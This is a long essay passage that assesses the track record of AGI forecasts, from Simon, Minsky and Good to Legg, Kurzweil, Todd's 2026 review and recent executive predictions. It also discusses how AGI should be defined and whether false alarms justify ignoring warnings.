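Simon's prediction that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" was false in 1980 and is still unfulfilled. Because he wrote "any", one job that no machine can do is enough to refute it, and no robot can plumb an old house.

In 1967, Minsky predicted that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. The prediction was false by its deadline in the mid-1990s, when computers could play chess and configure orders but could not hold a conversation or summarize a newspaper article. It is much closer to coming true now that LLMs can converse, summarize, translate, write software and prove theorems.

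Whether few compartments of the intellect remain beyond machines depends on how one divides it up. Machines are at work in nearly every school subject, but there are more gaps in the abilities an employee needs, such as learning a job over several months or noticing when a plan has gone wrong. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to spend the time "babysitting it for three hours". Williams suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

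Minsky set a fairly low standard for bringing a compartment of intellect within the machine's realm, since he counted the game-playing programs of 1967 as a beginning. By that standard, his prediction that few compartments would remain outside it has come true, about thirty years late. He also predicted that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Whether it has been is still open, because a system that needs constant supervision on an easy errand is a doubtful solution.

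### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this tendency, called the AI effect, around 1970 by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Under his definition AGI can never arrive, because each task stops counting as intelligence once a machine does it. The slogan would then be true forever, whatever machines could do.

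People may take little notice when a machine meets an old standard, as happened with the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program managed that in 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played a human character, the questioners chose it 73 percent of the time, so they were right 27 percent. Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late, and few people concluded that AGI had arrived.

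They had good reason not to, since five minutes of small talk tests only a few abilities. It is often right to drop a criterion that turns out to measure less than people thought. Chess was one, and there had always been evidence against it. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck that mentions brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional, and brilliant people who played badly.

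The Riemann hypothesis has already set off the same argument. Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate, called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as an obvious warning of dangerously advanced AI. Now that a machine has helped to prove it, others reply that skill in abstract fields such as mathematics and programming may not extend much further. They may be right, but their argument would be more convincing if they had made it before November.

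In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede question whether the result is a proof in the full sense. They argue that for most of history a proof contained ideas that mathematicians could understand and pass on, and that computer-checked certainty is no substitute for such ideas. The Riemann proof fails that standard for now. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

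It would be unfair to dismiss this objection as moving the goalposts, because the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a similar one to the four-color proof in 1979, decades before LLMs. The objection is a good reason to keep working on the Riemann proof, but it doesn't affect Simon and Newell's forecast, which was about proving a theorem, not explaining it to people. Not all AI proofs are so opaque, either. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an October AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

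### Announcing AGI early

People also make the opposite mistake and weaken the criterion until a machine meets it. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had convinced a third of its judges that it was human. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has announced AGI several times in 2026. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had arrived, and defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. An analyst on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, asked how AGI would affect demand for chips. Huang described how agents update their own instructions after each job, then said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI". He called such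 milestones "kind of senseless at this point" and said it mattered more that AI was doing useful work at a profit. Eleven days later he wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had achieved AGI.

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* objects in its title that Huang is selling GPUs, and Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive. According to AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again* (2026), The Verge agreed with Huang that the milestone was senseless, but because nobody agrees what AGI means or how to recognize it, so any announcement of it is arbitrary. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* adds that people cannot agree on which tasks, or which humans, a machine has to match.

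The phrase "for many tasks" is a more serious problem than Huang's motives. AGI differs from earlier AI because it is general, so "AGI for many tasks" comes close to a contradiction. By that standard, someone in the 1980s could have put a chess program, a checkers program and a few dozen expert systems on one computer and announced AGI. The Verge left out the qualification and reported that Huang had said his company had "achieved AGI". His actual claim was weaker, and most people would accept it if he had said only that AI now does many tasks as well as people do.

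### Agreeing about the machines but not about AGI

Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, agree about everything AI systems can do today. Both know that an LLM helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, that coding agents at OpenAI finish about half of the research tasks that take a person a few hours, and that no robot can replace a plumber. Anna uses "AGI" for a machine that can do most desk work about as well as an ordinary educated adult, and thinks it arrived this year. Ben uses it for a machine that could replace any worker, including the plumber, and thinks it is twenty years away. Each can say the other is wrong about AGI, but they differ only in what they mean by the term.

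Anna and Ben can find out whether they really disagree by dropping the word and asking each other about specific tasks. They might ask whether, by 2030, a large company will be able to close its accounts each year without an accountant, or a robot will be able to fix a leak in a house it has never entered. They were arguing about vocabulary if their answers match, but if Anna says yes and Ben says no, they disagree about the pace of progress and can check in 2030 who was right.

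Ben also has to apply his definition consistently. If he requires a robot plumber today, he cannot count an early forecast as a failure merely because the computers of its day could not chat, and he cannot replace that requirement once a robot can fix pipes. Likewise, if Anna counts ordinary desk work as enough for AGI now, she should judge Minsky by that standard too, and she should not describe today's systems as able to do everything people do.

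Forecasters can likewise mean different things by "human-level AI". AI Impacts gives an example from Alexander Kruel's interviews with AI researchers. Pei Wang took the term to mean a machine that processes information by roughly the same principles as people, even if its abilities differ from theirs. Nils Nilsson replaced the question with one about when AI would do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. Their dates would refer to different events, but a survey that recorded only the dates would have treated them as answers to the same question.

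### Definitions that can settle the dispute

Nilsson's definition can settle the dispute if someone first fixes the list of jobs and decides whether to count job titles or workers, and how much supervision a machine may have. Wang's definition cannot currently settle it because psychologists do not agree on the principles by which people process information. In general, a usable definition specifies the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, the required success rate and the amount of help allowed.

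A definition can meet all those conditions and still be poor, as the chess definition was. Huang's billion-dollar company is also a weak test. An analyst told Roytburg that it remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business. But if millions of people try, one may succeed through luck. Investors could also meet the definition on their own by overvaluing a company.

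Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a broader measure in 2025. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divided this into ten abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and memory, worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. People can dispute the equal weights, since a system that lacks one essential ability could still score 90, but they can see from the separate scores which ability is missing.

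Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bet. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. The tasks include following a new film well enough to laugh at the right moments and mastering a new video game within hours. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the idea of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but it also includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. If Brundage lost, it would therefore not show that AI falls short of an ordinary person.

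Halperin prefers to look for signs of AGI in the economy. He expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add roughly a point to real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. If investors believed the AI executives who talk of growth of 10 percent or more, real rates would be near 10 percent, but they are far lower. One advantage of this measure is that nobody can adjust interest rates to win an argument about AGI. However, rates reflect how much growth investors expect from AI, and a machine could meet every definition of AGI and still change the economy slowly if it cost too much to run or governments restricted its use.

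## How proponents of AGI use the same history

People who expect AGI soon also draw on the history of AI forecasts. They point out that skeptics have made confident predictions that failed, that most recent forecasts were too slow, and that a few dates predicted long ago still look reasonable. Some add that a long run of false alarms would not mean a danger isn't real. These arguments deserve the same scrutiny as the skeptics', including the question of who picked the examples.

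### What skeptics said machines could not do

Hubert Dreyfus has the best reputation of the early skeptics because he saw in 1965 that AI's first successes were not leading where researchers expected. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, he argued that programs for digital computers leave out three things people do when they think: use cues at the edge of their attention, tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that programmers could handle only the two that don't require these abilities. He therefore predicted that significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

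Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons, especially about the ambiguity of language, but pushed his conclusions to extremes. He suggested that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and that nobody could yet do anything directly toward building intelligent machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, win *Jeopardy!* and translate most passages at least understandably. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed these were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this, as they do other forecasters' later accounts of what they meant.

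Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would stall, but he blamed the digital computer as well as the methods. LLMs have made that error clearer, since they handle ambiguous sentences while running on digital computers. His defenders could answer that neural networks are the different sort of computer he had in mind because they imitate the brain, but that is a generous reading, since a neural network is a program running on ordinary digital chips.

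Dreyfus was also wrong about ping-pong, if Seymour Papert, a hostile critic, reported his argument accurately. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert mocked him for arguing in 1967 that a robot arm run by a digital computer would be too slow to play. Engineers at Bell Laboratories built a robot that played in the 1980s, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people.

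Skeptics of LLMs have made similar mistakes, which became apparent much sooner. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a language model would never learn this, however powerful it became. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. In 2023 Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, set a puzzle that models of the time failed, asking for a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. She thought models might learn to solve it by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked her forecast false and wrote that she had underestimated progress.

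In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fifteen months later AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But jessicata graded one of Marcus's own forecasts as correct. Early in 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

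These failures are a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that a particular task is beyond machines, but they are not evidence that AGI is near. A listener who stops trusting skeptics should return to the estimate they held before hearing from them, as should a listener who stops trusting enthusiasts. Skeptics' successes also need careful weighing, because someone who had predicted every year since 1956 that AGI would not arrive in the next twelve months would have been right all seventy or so times without knowing anything about AI.

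### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd's review, published in October 2026, is the most direct answer to the complaint that AI forecasts are always hype. He scored forecasts for the previous 18 months made by AI experts, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and himself. The superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who took their promises of six months to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

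The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, he expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

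Almost no one predicted how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027.

He offers two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he had put many of his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. He had also misread test scores. On the curve that benchmarks usually follow, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a very low score can be only a few steps from a high one.

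Todd is not neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he reports his own misses and admits that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high. The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI capabilities and revenue would grow. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

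One famous forecast, AI 2027, was too fast, at least on most measures. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of progress were advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's count.

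Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They did much better on test scores than on anything else:

| What they forecast | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
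|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

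These enthusiasts predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, while Todd, forecasting later, expected a lower score for 2026. So "almost everyone" underestimated the pace of progress only if one leaves out this group, which had expected fast progress all along. The group also greatly overestimated public concern about AI.

### The researchers' short-range record

Older surveys of AI researchers give a less flattering picture of experts. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 survey by Katja Grace, in which 352 researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. By 2023 they had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. They had chosen 2023 for the essay, which was exactly right, and only one result fell outside their 90 percent range. (They had been confident that AI would beat the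 best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.)

When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different researchers, the answers looked very inaccurate. Nine milestones were reached earlier than expected and none later. Three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. The researchers also gave future dates for things that had already happened. A program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but their median estimate for when AI would play well enough to win that tournament was 2027.

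The score of nine to nothing exaggerates the failure, though. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet be late in 2023. This is the reverse of the distortion that makes failed AGI forecasts look too optimistic. The ranges are better evidence. Eight of the 32 milestones arrived so soon that the researchers had given less than a 10 percent chance of it. If their ranges had been accurate, about three at most should have done so.

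Alexander, like Muehlhauser, suspects that respondents choose whatever number of years sounds right. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. Such guesses were accurate when progress happened to match them, but in mathematics the 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, about forty years too late.

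### From test scores to AGI dates

Epoch AI's review contains a good reason for proponents to be cautious about using this record to support their AGI dates. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If both groups predict the next year equally well, their accuracy cannot show whose AGI date is right.

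Much of their disagreement is about what the tests mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, and he can hold that view while expecting test scores to rise quickly, because he doesn't think the scores are strong evidence of how close AGI is. Like METR's tasks, even the tests of AI research are tidier than the real work. The revenue figures are harder for someone like Erdil to dismiss, since customers presumably pay for work they find useful, but a company can earn a great deal from a system that falls well short of AGI.

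Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how differently one person can do at the two tasks. She came third of the 421 in the survey for 2025. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated when AI would be able to do everything people do. She estimated how much computing power the brain has and how much it would take to train a machine with that much. She then projected how fast computers would get cheaper and spending on them would grow, to find when someone could afford the training. Her median date was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, perhaps rightly, partly because language models had impressed her, she had overestimated the cost of computing, and she had lowered the standard the machine had to meet.

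### Dates chosen from trends in computing power

Cotra's report belongs to a tradition that proponents often cite as the success story of AI forecasting. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all projected the growth of computing power to estimate when it would be enough for human-level intelligence. Their predictions of when a given amount of computing power would be available are easy to check, but their estimates of how much intelligence requires and how soon the software will follow rest on judgment.

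Moravec predicted hardware well. Graphics cards at roughly the $1,000 he had named for the 2020s now do tens of trillions of arithmetic operations a second, or more at the lower precision that neural networks use, which is not far from what he predicted. He was much less accurate about when machines would match people. In 1978 he thought machines might equal people in about ten years. In 1988, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, he was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. His date had moved 22 years later in ten years, faster than I. J. Good's did. Moravec counts as a success only if one ignores his forecasts from before 1998.

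Kurzweil's record is unusually well documented. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order. They counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 judgments, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the predictions were specific. A separate group of volunteers, working under looser conditions, judged 57 percent false or weakly false.

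Kurzweil graded himself much more generously. Investigations he commissioned found him right on 102 of 108 predictions by one count and 127 of 147 by another. Someone who doesn't notice his mistakes cannot learn much from them, and Armstrong and colleagues advise paying more attention to Kurzweil's model than to his judgment.

Armstrong and colleagues accept only the narrow version of Kurzweil's model, that computing power grows exponentially. They argue that his broader law, under which life and technology evolve faster and faster in the same way, is better read as a literary device, because a meteor or a worse Black Death would have shifted all the dates. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 looks far more plausible than it did twenty years ago, but nobody can score it yet.

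Legg's forecast is the proponents' strongest example. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a 2009 blog post, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI. His average was later, 2028, because he allowed some chance of it arriving in the 2030s, and he was 90 percent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg co-founded DeepMind the next year and repeated the forecast at the end of 2011. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that Legg started from the expectation that computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second would be commonplace by 2020. No supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022.

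Unlike Moravec, Legg has barely moved his date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now gives even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would include achievements such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years after that. If in 2009 he meant the ordinary human level, his forecast hasn't changed, but if he meant the full range of human thought, it is now several years later, though still within his original range.

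His shorter forecast was less accurate. In 2011 he also expected, within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. In 2022 DeepMind released Gato, one network that could chat, caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato came more than two years late and could not process sound.

Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2024 that the founders had seen the company's plan as a twenty-year project in 2010 and were on track. He also mentioned the joke that such projects are always twenty years away. He was recalling the plan at a time when AI was doing well, and people tend to remember having been right. Legg's 2009 post makes his account more credible, because 2030, when the twenty years would end, is well within the range Legg published then. The claim to be on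 track is still a forecast, and will remain one until AGI is built.

Proponents also choose these three from a larger group of forecasters. Other futurists made long-range predictions in the 1990s, and even Dylan Matthews, who now thinks AI forecasters deserve much more trust, cites the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, as a case of such speculation going badly wrong. If enough people choose dates between 2000 and 2060, some will look accurate whenever AGI arrives. To Legg's credit, he published a full range and kept to it, so people can say he was wrong if 2036 passes without AGI.

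### Whether false alarms make a danger unreal

Some proponents concede that the forecasts have been poor and reply that it is still foolish to ignore them. People leave a building when the smoke detector goes off, even if burnt toast has set it off nine times before, because leaving costs a few minutes and staying could cost a life. In general, a precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

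where *p* is the chance of the danger, *L* is the loss it would cause, *e* is the share of that loss the precaution would prevent, and *C* is the precaution's cost. Suppose that there is a 5 percent chance of AGI within twenty years, that an unprepared world would lose $1 trillion, and that preparations costing $1 billion would prevent a tenth of the loss. The preparations are worth 0.05 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so they are a good investment. They would remain worthwhile until the chance fell below 1 percent, and a poor record of forecasts cannot push it that low by itself.

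This is a sound reply to anyone who treats "the forecasts have failed" as a reason to do nothing, but it does not make the forecasts more accurate. Its obvious weakness is that someone can always imagine a larger loss. If human extinction is counted as a million times as bad as taking the precaution, a chance of slightly more than one in a million is enough to justify a fully effective precaution, and anyone predicting extinction could claim a chance that high. The argument therefore requires a probability based on something other than the warning itself, and some reason to think the precaution would work.

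The programmer Maciej Cegłowski began *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against fears of AI, with a fear that physicists were able to check. In 1945, those preparing to test the atomic bomb asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire, since fusing nitrogen nuclei releases energy. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AGI, so fears about it are harder to confirm or dismiss than the one in 1945.

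Unequal consequences can also favor opposite precautions, as I. J. Good's work shows. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) went back to Good's paper on November 15 because the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. He had seen people cite only one paragraph of it, in which Good describes a machine that designs better machines and calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

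The paper opens with a different thought: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Kaufman thinks Good feared that people would destroy themselves without one. Kaufman thinks the current rush to build AI could get everyone killed, and he had been at a protest for AI regulation the day before. Both men see a small or moderate chance of catastrophe as a reason to act, but Good wanted to build the machine quickly and Kaufman wants companies to stop.

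Good's forecast, like Simon's and Minsky's, was therefore mainly a promise, and calling the old forecasts "false alarms" misdescribes them. Proponents today draw on Good's reasoning about what an ultraintelligent machine would do. His missed date neither refutes nor supports that reasoning, because no such machine has existed to test it. He was probably wrong about how one would be developed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that designing one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, but the developers of LLMs have made their progress so far with little understanding of either.

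In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews recalls a 2015 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. He attended as a journalist and found that many people there wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. He wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that did not exist could distract them from helping the poor and animals. He now says he was obviously wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he had distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination.

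His worry about distraction was fair, because attention to one danger does take money and time from other causes. His change of mind is modest. He would once have dismissed a prediction of 30 percent annual economic growth, and now he is extremely skeptical but listens to the argument. He thinks the AI forecasters were right that the technology might matter enormously and would probably improve quickly, which is a much weaker claim than a date for AGI. He may also remember the people he met in 2015 partly because they succeeded. One co-founded Anthropic, another shaped the character of its model Claude, and a third founded a well-known research group. People at the same conference whose bets failed would be less likely to appear in his essay.

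### Missed deadlines since 2010

Recent AI enthusiasts have also made many predictions that did not come true on time. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, which critics usually leave out. The ten-year deadline has now arrived too, and hospitals still need radiologists. Writing for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton admits his mistake, and presents it as evidence that AI makes workers more productive without eliminating their jobs. As with Simon, the forecast about what machines could do is separate from the forecast about employment, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work.

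In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within a year. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. The six-month deadline fell in September 2025, and jessicata judged the forecast false. Commenters disagreed about whether he had meant lines of code or economically useful code, but one linked to an assessment that the forecast was wrong even for lines of code at Anthropic. AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which fits Todd's advice to allow up to 18 months for what executives promise in six.

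Elon Musk's forecasts come closest to the pattern that skeptics describe, though his dates have been about one year away rather than twenty. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". That deadline is the end of this month. Victor Taelin, a programmer who runs a small AI company, has also predicted AGI about a year ahead. In 2024 he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He then predicted that AGI would more likely than not arrive in 2026.

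How common such failures are depends on who compiles the list:

| Scorecard | How the compilers chose the forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" public predictions | 4 of 5 settled forecasts missed |
| jessicata | Notable predictions about 2025 that she came across | Mostly too fast |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Their own scenario | Progress at 65 to 75 percent of the predicted pace |
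| Epoch AI | A survey of 421 mostly enthusiastic volunteers | Close on test scores, far too low on revenue |
| Todd | Expert and public panels, company leaders and himself | Mostly too slow |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists only one hit, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It lists four misses: Hinton on radiologists, Amodei on code, Musk on superhuman AI, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, although Altman wrote only that this "may" happen. Predictions that attract attention are usually bold, so a list of them will contain many failures even if most people are too cautious. Jessicata acknowledges a similar bias in her sample, because people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to impress. Asking everyone on a panel the same questions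 avoids this problem, although whoever writes the questions still decides what the panel measures.

Alexander observes that people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late each see bias in the other side's forecasts but not in their own. Both sides can even use the same forecast. Proponents cite Legg's dates as a success, while The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists them as a failed prediction for 2018, on the grounds that Legg had considered that year plausible and it passed without human-level AI. But 2018 was the bottom of his 90 percent range, so he had thought AGI very unlikely to come that soon, and the range does not end for another ten years.
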